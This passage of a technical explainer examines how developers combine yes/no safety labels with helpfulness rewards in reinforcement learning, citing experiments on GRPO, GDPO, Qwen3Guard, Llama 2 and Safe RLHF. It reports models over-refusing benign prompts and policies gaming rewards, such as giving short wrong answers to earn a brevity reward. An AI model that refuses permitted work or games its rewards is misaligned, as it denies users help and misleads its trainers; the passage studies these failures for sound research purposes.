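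If the developers add the two labels, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.33^2} \approx 1.05$. Safety then has a correlation of $0.33/1.05 \approx 0.31$ with the advantage, and helpfulness has a correlation of $1/1.05 \approx 0.95$. If they first recode helpfulness to run from 0 to 1, its standard deviation falls to 0.25 and safety has more influence. The table compares both methods with separate normalisation, where the final sum has been rescaled to the same spread as the others.

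| Method | Correlation, safety | Correlation, helpfulness | Advantage of the unsafe answer | Advantage of a safe answer scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, helpfulness from 1 to 5 | 0.31 | 0.95 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Add, helpfulness from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −2.11 | −0.30 |
| Normalise separately, then add | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.87 | −0.44 |

With the first method, training discourages the unsafe answer exactly as much as a safe answer that is one point less helpful. With the second, it discourages the unsafe answer seven times as strongly. Separate normalisation gives the unsafe answer a safety score of −2.65 and each safe answer +0.38.

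The safety label is the same yes/no verdict in all three rows, so whether safety counts for too much or too little depends on how the developers code and normalise the labels, not on its coarseness alone. A yes/no label beside a five-point score will often have too little influence. But when both labels run from 0 to 1, the yes/no label often has the larger spread, because all its values lie at the ends of the range. For the five answers about parked cars, the standard deviation is 0.49 for the yes/no safety label and 0.39 for the graded one.

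*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether unequal influence is a mistake depends on what the weights mean. If a developer thinks that making an unsafe answer safe is worth one point of helpfulness, adding the raw labels expresses that judgement correctly, and normalising them separately would distort it. Probably few developers choose a five-point scale with that exchange rate in mind. But equal influence is no more natural as a default, and Ichihara and colleagues themselves warn that it can be unsuitable when one objective has priority, as with safety and style.

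Separate normalisation also makes the labels' relative weight vary from prompt to prompt, since it divides each reward by its spread within the group. In a group of eight, the safety label's effective weight is about 3 when one answer is unsafe and 2 when four are. Olaleye and colleagues note that for yes/no rewards in groups of four, the spread is either zero or nearly constant. The problem is greater for continuous scores, whose spread can be very small without being zero.

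Normalising rewards also does not stop correlated rewards from counting the same thing several times. When Olaleye and colleagues trained models to call software tools, the overlap between rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of the normalised sum with two rewards and 57% with four. Their method for removing the overlap can overcorrect. On mathematics problems where the rewards for accuracy and format were nearly identical, it gave format a negative weight, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

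### When every answer gets the same label

If all eight answers are safe, the yes/no label has no spread and contributes nothing to the advantage under any of the three methods. This happens more often as the policy improves. If seven-eighths of its answers to a prompt are safe, about 34% of groups of eight will be entirely safe, and if 99% are safe, about 92% will be. A graded label may still differ between the answers in these groups, so it can keep affecting training after a yes/no label has stopped.

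When one reward is tied, even a tiny second reward can determine the whole advantage. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this for a main reward that is the same for every answer, plus an extra reward $b_i$ with a small coefficient $\lambda$. If $\bar{b}$ is the mean of the extra reward and $s_b$ its standard deviation, then

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda b_i - \lambda \bar{b}}{\lambda s_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar{b}}{s_b}$$

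In such a group, the coefficient cancels, so making it ten times smaller changes nothing. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that, as a result, training agents with a small added reward for predictions collapsed at all three coefficients tested, which covered a tenfold range.

The same calculation magnifies small differences within a single reward. In *TreeRPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compare four answers scoring 0, 0, 1 and 1 with four scoring 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. Dividing by the spread gives both groups advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. They instead divide by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean score, which gives advantages of ±2 in the first group and ±0.04 in the second. They also drop any group whose highest and lowest scores differ by 0.1 or less.

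A score gap of 0.02 may be real or may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a score as true quality plus random error. If a group's answers are equally good, all the spread in their scores is error, and dividing by that spread produces advantages as large as those from real differences.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's continuous scores, with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. On mathematics problems, the division made little difference with right-or-wrong labels, which contain essentially no noise.

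A coarse label can protect training from noise by treating nearly equal answers as ties. One reward in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) includes a classifier's estimate of whether an answer is a refusal, rounded to two decimal places so that tiny fluctuations do not produce advantages. This protection is limited, because if seven answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.98, dividing by the group's standard deviation still turns that gap into a large advantage.

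The division can also bias a reward that has no such noise. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained to state probabilities for chance outcomes became overconfident with the division but were well calibrated without it.

Without the division, small differences in reward produce small updates, which can slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when training follows the raw reward, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the reward across the initial policy's answers. Cutting the variance by a factor of eight therefore doubles this minimum time, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

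To test this, researchers treated a high-quality reward model's scores as the true standard and compressed them without changing their order. The compressed scores were perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111. The researchers compared them with ordinarily trained reward models. The most variable of these had a variance of 0.630 but ranked only 66% of the policy's own answers correctly.

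The perfectly accurate reward model improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the seven rewards tested, the gain in true reward during the first epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These correlations come from only seven rewards, one of which was built to have high accuracy and low variance. Accuracy mattered more over longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall.

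The main experiments used an algorithm that does not divide by the spread of the rewards. When rewards vary little, learning is slow without this division and more sensitive to noise with it. Adding levels to a safety label helps only if they distinguish between answers the policy is likely to write.

### Different answers, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way that adding labels together can lose information. With two answers and two yes/no rewards, each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. When the totals differ, they are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. In all three cases, GRPO gives the lower-scoring answer an advantage of −1 and the higher-scoring one +1. (The paper reports ±0.71 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) An answer that beats its rival on both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that beats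 it on a single reward.

With only two answers, dividing by the spread would give −1 and +1 even if the rewards had a hundred levels, so the yes/no labels don't cause this particular collapse. In larger groups, coarse labels do contribute, because an answer that earns only the first reward has the same total as one that earns only the second.

GDPO normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Before the rescaling, an answer that wins on both rewards has an advantage of +2, and an answer that wins on one and ties on the other has +1.

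Normalising each reward separately can still leave different answers with the same advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues consider three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Once normalised, the two rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the answers remain tied. This contradicts the researchers' statement that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages.

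When safety and helpfulness rewards are exactly opposite, a safe but unhelpful refusal and a helpful but unsafe answer can earn one point each, and neither method then prefers one to the other. If the rewards are graded and only nearly opposite, the total reward has a very small spread, and dividing by that spread can magnify noise, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out.

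Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO by training models to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
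| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The model still learned the format under GRPO, even though the format reward had a narrower range. GDPO improved both correctness and format, so it did more than shift weight toward format.

The 0% is surprising because Li, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the division helped. They used a single noisy quality score, while this experiment used two rewards on different scales. Within a group, the division affects both rewards equally. But when a group's answers differ only in format, it raises that difference to the same scale as differences in other groups. Without the division, such groups may count for too little compared with groups where correctness differs by several points.

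The benefit of GDPO has been smaller elsewhere. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. Average accuracy with GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

### When one reward is easier to earn

Training can prioritize one label over another even when both use the same scale. In a second experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on mathematics with two yes/no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness initially fell.

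Reducing the weight on length had surprisingly little effect. For a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why a policy learns to pursue the easier of two rewards. Suppose a policy can either write a short guess, which always earns the brevity reward, or work carefully, which earns the correctness reward 70% of the time but is never brief. With equal weights, the guess earns 1 and the careful answer averages 0.7. They prove that in a simplified model of GRPO, the policy ends up always choosing the easier reward, even if it starts out favouring the harder one. The result covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives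 credit for earning just one.

In this example, a brevity weight below 0.7 would favour careful work. On a harder problem, where careful work succeeds 20% of the time, the weight would have to be below 0.2. This makes it hard to find one weight that suits every prompt. In the experiments, lower weights delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Separate normalisation also failed. One model trained on summed rewards gave a wrong eight-token answer to a question about remainders.

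The remedy in *GDPO* is to condition the easier reward on the harder one:

$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is a threshold that the developers choose. In the mathematics experiment, an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. The table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter model.

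| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning recovered accuracy but produced more overlong answers, a trade-off that a developer who puts correctness first would want. It also made the weights work as intended, since lowering the weight on the conditioned length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

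Li, Woo and colleagues found a larger effect with a similar rule. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for correctness and brevity, then gave it four attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct on 22.0% of problems when they added the two rewards, and on 58.1% when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers. The second model's answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

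Conditioning one reward on another requires developers to decide which comes first, and safety training uses several versions of this gate. The policy must also earn the harder reward at least occasionally. If both labels are yes/no and no answer in a group earns the harder reward, every answer totals zero and the group provides no advantage.

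## Does a yes/no safety label push a model towards refusing?

A refusal rarely contains anything unsafe, so refusing is a reliable way to earn a safety reward. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how common refusals can become when a yes/no safety verdict is the only reward. Qwen3Guard is a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts and answers as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or write out its thinking first.

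The team compared two rewards. The guard-only reward depended on safety alone:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the thinking and the answer are both "safe"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hybrid reward also used a score $u$ from a separate reward model for helpfulness:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, u) & \text{if the thinking or the answer is "unsafe"} \\ \min(-5, u) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

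An unsafe answer therefore earned −10 at most and a refusal −5 at most, while any other answer earned its helpfulness score.

All the training prompts were harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, some of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The team generated eight answers to each prompt and discarded the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 training samples with thinking and 6,700 without. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Two other models judged safety, so the trained model could not score well merely by exploiting Qwen3Guard's errors.

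| Mode | Training reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| With thinking | None | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The refusal rates do not separate harmful prompts from benign ones. Most of the guard-only model's refusals were probably appropriate, because 90.5% of the test prompts were harmful. But if the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model without thinking refused about 2,135 of them, including at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts (64%). The same calculation for the model with thinking gives a minimum of about half.

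The hybrid model refused less often than the original model but was still much safer. It must have responded to most harmful requests in a way that WildGuard counted as neither unsafe nor a refusal. The two judges disagreed more about these responses. Their safety rates differed by 11.6 points for the hybrid model without thinking, but by only 0.3 points for the guard-only one. Refusals are easier to classify than answers that engage with a harmful request.

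### What changed between the two rewards

The experiment does not show that a coarse safety label causes refusals, because the hybrid reward also sorts answers into a few categories. Unlike the guard-only reward, it rewards helpfulness and penalises refusals. It also penalises "unsafe" answers but not "controversial" ones, which earned nothing under the guard-only reward.

A model that refuses every prompt gets the maximum guard-only reward. A safety scale with a hundred levels would have the same weakness if refusals got the top grade. None of the training prompts was benign, so the training included no cases where refusing was a mistake.

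Changing the training prompts is another way to discourage refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trains a model by scoring answers to harmful prompts on safety and answers to harmless or ambiguous prompts on whether they complete the task. Mixing in ambiguous prompts reduced refusals while maintaining safety. The Qwen experiment varied only the reward, so it cannot show how much a better mix of prompts would have helped.

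### Scoring the five answers

The five answers about parked cars show what a yes/no label does when helpfulness also counts. The table shows the results of adding the label to helpfulness and of multiplying the two.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Yes/no safety label | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B. Refusal with advice | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| C. General overview | 0.7 | 1 | **1.7** | **0.7** |
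| D. One detail too specific | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| E. Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The general overview scores highest either way. If the judge makes no errors and helpfulness has some weight, a yes/no label rewards the most helpful answer that is still safe, so the label's coarseness alone does not push a model towards refusing.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this directly. Its judge, a commercial model called Jev, outputs the probability that an answer is harmful. In one version of the training, the reward on harmful prompts was 1 minus that probability. In another, the probability was rounded to a yes/no label, so the reward was 1 if it was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training set. On the rest, both versions rewarded the model for not refusing.

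Llama-3.1-8B was trained twice with each reward, and each cell gives the results of both runs. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard include safe prompts that look dangerous.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals of safe prompts, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
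| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Yes/no label | 16.3%, 16.7% | 4.8%, 2.8% | 9.0%, 24.0% |

The yes/no label did not increase over-refusal. Both runs trained on it refused fewer safe prompts than the untrained model, but they were also less safe than the runs trained on the probability. Two runs per reward is a small sample, and Lee and colleagues note that checkpoints from a single run often differed more from each other than the rewards did.

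One reason for the weaker effect is that the yes/no label produced more ties. All eight answers got the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70 to 75% with the probability. The label also doesn't reward making an answer safer once it passes, so an answer with a 45% chance of being harmful earns as much as one with a 1% chance. The probability continues to reward safer answers, and the safest answer is often a refusal.

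A finer reward can lead to more refusals. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the probability as the reward, its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. With yes/no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini on the harmful prompts, the refusal rates were 19.2% and 15.5%. The judge differed as well as the type of label, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of a finer label.

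Over-refusal also varies between models trained on yes/no labels. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied plain GRPO with yes/no safety rewards and used it as a baseline for four reasoning models. The table gives results before and after training.

| Model | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Refusals of safe prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
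| Qwen3-4B | 43.0% → 34.5% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% → 30.1% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 53.2% → 36.5% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 49.7% → 12.4% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

Over-refusal rose most in the model whose harmful answers fell most. In the two Qwen models, training had little effect on over-refusal or harmful answers. The Qwen Team had trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to refuse almost everything, but it first removed the prompts on which all eight answers tied. Removing those prompts may be why its training had so much more effect.

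### When the judge makes mistakes

The five answers look different if the judge sometimes fails an acceptable one. Suppose that it calls the overview (C) unsafe with probability $p$ and always passes the refusal with advice (B). If developers multiply the labels, C earns 0.7 when it passes and 0 when it fails. B then has the higher expected reward if

$$0.7(1-p) < 0.3, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.57.$$

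When the safety and helpfulness scores are added, C gets at least its 0.7 for helpfulness even if the judge fails it on safety. B's total is 1.3, so refusing scores higher on average only if the judge fails C more than 40% of the time.

A large penalty changes this. If an unsafe verdict costs −10, as in the hybrid reward, and any other answer earns its helpfulness, B is better if

$$0.7(1-p) - 10p < 0.3, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.04.$$

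One wrong verdict in 25 is then enough to make refusing the better choice. The label is still yes or no, and only the penalty for failing has changed. The hybrid reward avoids this problem by also penalising refusals, which score −5. If B scores −5, $p$ must exceed 0.53 for B to do better than C. The exact figures depend on the scale of the helpfulness score, but the penalty for refusing can offset much of the incentive to refuse created by the penalty for unsafe answers.

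These thresholds use raw rewards. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, which weakens a very large penalty. Suppose a group has four copies of B and four of C, an unsafe verdict scores −10, and refusals carry no penalty. If the judge assesses each C independently, the threshold rises from 0.04 to about 0.26. If it passes or fails all four together, the threshold is 0.5 whatever the size of the penalty, because the advantages are always +1 and −1. A policy therefore responds differently to a judge that errs at random than to one that consistently fails overviews on certain topics.

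Uncertainty about the prompt can push a model towards refusing, just as uncertainty about the verdict can. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions about images, and one reward deliberately favoured refusals. On a risky prompt, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. On a benign prompt, refusing lost 1.5 points and answering earned 1.5. A model that could not tell which kind of prompt it had would score higher on average by refusing if the chance of a risky prompt was above one third. On ambiguous prompts, refusing earned 2 points and answering earned 0.5.

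A second reward changed these payoffs and also awarded up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. With a 2-billion-parameter model and clear-cut prompts, the share of responses that a stronger model classed as reward hacking, including needless refusals, fell from 42.6% to 25.5%. Without the word-matching points, the new payoffs would have put the threshold for those prompts at about 0.36, close to the original one-third, so most of the improvement probably came from rewarding the content of the answer.

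### How often do acceptable answers fail?

The value of $p$ depends partly on the labelling rule. A rule that counts every doubtful answer as unsafe makes $p$ high for overviews, even when raters apply it perfectly. The annotation guidelines in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) take the opposite approach and count a doubtful answer as unsafe only if it contains something that is actually unsafe. *AgentAuditor* (2025) uses both approaches. Experts flagged ambiguous records of AI agents' behaviour, which the benchmark's strict and lenient versions handle differently.

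People and language models also disagree about which answers are safe. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers, crowdworkers agreed on the yes/no safety label 81.68% of the time. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues had five language models label the dataset's answers about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of them.

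These figures give a rough idea of the error rate. If two raters each independently mislabel a fraction $e$ of the answers, they disagree on a fraction $2e(1-e)$. On that assumption, the crowdworkers would mislabel about 10% of the answers, and the language models between 5% and 11%.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) gives a similar figure using a different method. Three people checked 76 answers that an automated judge had called unsafe and 76 that it had called safe. They considered 5, 7 and 15 of the "unsafe" answers safe, and each considered at most 3 of the "safe" answers unsafe. When their judgements are combined, the automated judge had called unsafe about 11% of the answers they considered safe. All three people co-authored the paper, and the sample had equal numbers of safe and unsafe verdicts, while real training data may not.

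An error rate of 10% exceeds the 0.04 threshold but none of the others. But this rate is an average over all answers, including flat refusals and other easy cases. Errors should be most common on overviews like C. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, has a third label, "sensitive", that also covers cases with no majority. Its annotators agreed much less often on this label than on "safe" or "harmful". They also agreed less about answers than about prompts.

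Lee and colleagues measured the error rate on borderline answers more directly. In another version of their experiment, they sent answers to GPT-4o-mini for a yes/no verdict whenever Jev was uncertain. In a sample of such answers from the runs trained on Jev's probability, human annotators considered 31 harmless. GPT-4o-mini labeled 18 of those 31 (58%) harmful, an error rate higher than every threshold calculated above.

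When this judge handled the uncertain cases, Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 25.6% to 49.7% and from 15.7% to 39.3%, compared with using the probability alone. The calculation predicts this rise if errors on borderline answers drive refusals. But refusals on XSTest hardly changed, and in one of the two Qwen runs, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 76.9% to 17.7%. The human labels are also uncertain, since the two annotators often disagreed.

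The reasons raters disagree affect which refusals a model learns. Oesterling and colleagues examined DICES, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters seemed to judge the whole conversation instead of the model's response, so they rated safe replies to harmful requests as unsafe. Others marked a response as unsafe because it changed the subject without explicitly refusing, or because it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Safety experts had labelled the examples of all three patterns as safe.

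A rater who objects to changing the subject might also fail some versions of B, the refusal with advice. The flat refusal would then be the only answer sure to pass. Clearer instructions could correct the raters who judged the wrong text, but whoever writes the safety policy has to decide whether changing the subject is good enough.

The Qwen Team found that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in its guard model's training data changed the model's verdicts on borderline cases. A developer could therefore raise $p$ by accident, without changing the policy.

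### Beyond the line

A yes/no label can also make a policy less safe. In the table of sums, full instructions (E) score 1.0 and the overview with one detail too many (D) scores 0.8. Both fail the safety test, so E scores higher only because it is more helpful. Once an answer is unsafe, adding the safety and helpfulness scores rewards further harmful detail if it makes the answer more helpful.

This matters little while the policy also writes safe answers, since C scores 1.7, more than either D or E. It matters more when GRPO compares a group containing only Ds and Es. Every answer in the group then has the same safety label, so training favours full instructions, however small the weight on helpfulness.

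Chen and colleagues found that, early in training, about half of the groups of eight answers to harmful prompts were entirely unsafe. Their reward covered only safety, so all eight answers in these groups received the same reward and had zero advantage. On difficult prompts, the models kept giving unsafe answers, which became more varied during training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a common extra term in the training objective that rewards variety without regard to safety. Adding a helpfulness reward could make the problem worse by favouring the most useful of the unsafe answers.

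Multiplication removes this incentive because D and E both earn zero. The hybrid reward has much the same effect, since both earn −10 unless their helpfulness scores are even lower. But neither rule rewards the policy for moving from E back to D, which would reduce harm. If a policy writes only Es, training can't reinforce C until the policy produces one by chance.

Lee and colleagues also used another guard model to look for harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. With the yes/no label, these rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of answers to harmful prompts in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. With the probability, they fell from 1.5% to 0.5% and from 1.7% to 1.3%. These percentages are probably too high, because when people audited two other runs trained on the probability, they judged only 13.3% of the passed answers flagged by the guard model to be actually harmful. The opposite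 trends are still evidence that rounding the judge's output weakened safety training.

### What the "controversial" label reveals

To create its third label, "controversial", the Qwen Team split the guard model's training data in half and, on each half, trained a strict and a lenient version with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as "controversial" when the strict and lenient verdicts differed.

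To test the effect of the third label, the team also trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model without it. The table compares F1 scores, which combine what share of unsafe items a classifier finds with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. A model with the third label has two scores, one counting "controversial" as unsafe and the other counting it as safe.

| Benchmark | Judges | Two labels only | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
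|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | Prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| SafeRLHF | Answers | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| XSTest | Answers | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |

Treating controversial prompts as safe raised scores by about ten points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which have permissive labels. The same choice lowered the score by almost eleven points on Aegis, which has stricter labels. The two-label model could not satisfy both policies, so it scored between the strict and lenient readings on all three prompt benchmarks. Its "unsafe" label would not distinguish content that almost everyone rejects from content that only a strict policy forbids.

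Part of the third label's advantage comes from scoring each benchmark two ways and keeping the better score, which a developer can do only after learning which policy applies. The differences were smaller for answers than for prompts. On XSTest the better score only equalled the two-label model's, and on SafeRLHF it was 2.1 points higher. A safety reward judges answers, so a forced yes or no probably distorts it less than it distorts a filter on users' prompts.

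## How much depends on the rule that combines safety with helpfulness?

In the parked-car example, refusing became the better choice once a judge failed enough of the acceptable overviews. That threshold ranged from 4% to 57%, depending only on how developers combined a yes/no safety label with helpfulness. Developers have also used gates, limits and routing, which require different things from the safety label.

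### Llama 2's gate

A gate lets one reward count only if another passes a threshold. Meta used one to train the chat version of its 2023 model, as *Llama 2* (2023) explains. The company trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Both learned from comparisons in which raters chose the better of two answers and graded the strength of their preference in four steps. For safety, raters also recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta tagged the prompts that seemed likely to draw unsafe answers. If $R_h$ and $R_s$ are the helpfulness and safety scores, each between 0 and 1, the combined reward was

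$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta used only the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the safety score fell below 0.15, and only the helpfulness score otherwise. It then rescaled the reward without changing how the answers ranked.

One of Meta's published examples shows how much can depend on the tag. An answer explaining how the people behind a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The rule would give it 0.98 on an untagged prompt and 0.21 on a tagged one.

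In another example, six versions of the model, trained with increasing amounts of safety data, played a woman with strong opinions about pizza. The user invited her for a slice after work. The prompt was harmless but contained the word "abomination". The version with the most safety data turned down the invitation and lectured the user about respect. Its refusal scored 0.70 for safety, higher than four of the other five answers. For helpfulness it scored only 0.04, while the others scored between 0.81 and 0.92. The refusal would earn the second-highest reward with a tag but the lowest without one.

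Near the threshold, the formula can also reward an answer that narrowly fails the safety check more than a refusal that passes it. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt receives its safety score, which can be almost 0.15, while a safe refusal receives its helpfulness score, which may be only 0.04. The Qwen Team's hybrid reward avoids this by penalising unsafe answers more heavily than refusals.

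On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe answers scored above it. Raters had marked both answers unsafe in 35% of the training pairs and one answer unsafe in another 18%, so about 44% of the answers were unsafe. If the test set had a similar mix, only about 5% of safe answers scored below the threshold. Such errors would be far too rare to make refusing worthwhile on untagged prompts, where the larger problem was unsafe answers scoring above the threshold.

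The safety score was also least reliable for the finer distinctions. The safety reward model matched the raters' choice on 94.3% of pairs in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe, but on only 56.9% of pairs in which both were safe. On a tagged prompt with no unsafe answers, the score would therefore have ranked the answers little better than chance. Part of the reason is probably that people also find such pairs hard to rank.

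The coarse label, by contrast, was clearly useful. When Meta added a term for it to the training loss, the reward model caught 90.4% of unsafe answers at a threshold of 0.5, up from 73.0%, and ranked pairs slightly better. The finer labels, which graded the strength of preference, had a less expected effect in the helpfulness reward model, where they pushed the scores towards two extremes, closer to a yes or no.

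Meta also measured false refusals on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. The rate on these prompts rose from 15% to 27% as the company added safety data, while the rate on ordinary prompts never exceeded about 0.05%. The experiment varied the amount of safety data but not the gate, so it can't show how much of the increase came from rewarding safety alone on tagged prompts.

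### Safe RLHF's limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. For safety, Dai and colleagues trained what they call a cost model, whose score $C$ is higher for more harmful answers. If $y_1$ is the more harmful answer in a pair, and $u$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the loss is

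$$L = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(u_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(u_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the others use the yes/no labels to push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and the scores of safe answers below it.

Comparisons alone cannot determine where zero, the line between safe and unsafe answers, belongs on the cost scale. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the costs for each prompt can shift up or down independently of those for other prompts. Suppose two answers about baking bread have costs of −6 and −4, and two answers about building a weapon have costs of 4 and 6. A model that gave both pairs costs of −1 and 1 would fit the comparisons equally well, but it would classify one bread answer as unsafe and one weapon answer as safe. In the first round of training, both answers were safe or both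 were unsafe in about 85% of the pairs, and ranking such a pair gives no information about where zero belongs.

Dai and colleagues tested this by training a model on the harmlessness comparisons alone. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safe/unsafe labels. The full cost model ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly and matched 95.6% of the labels.

The limit needs that zero. Let $\bar R$ be the policy's average helpfulness, $\bar C$ its average cost and $c$ the highest average cost the developers allow. The policy learns to maximise

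$$\frac{\bar R - \lambda\,(\bar C - c)}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a multiplier that sets the weight on safety. At $\lambda = 1$, safety and helpfulness each have half the weight, and at $\lambda = 4$, safety has 80%. After each step, training also updates the multiplier:

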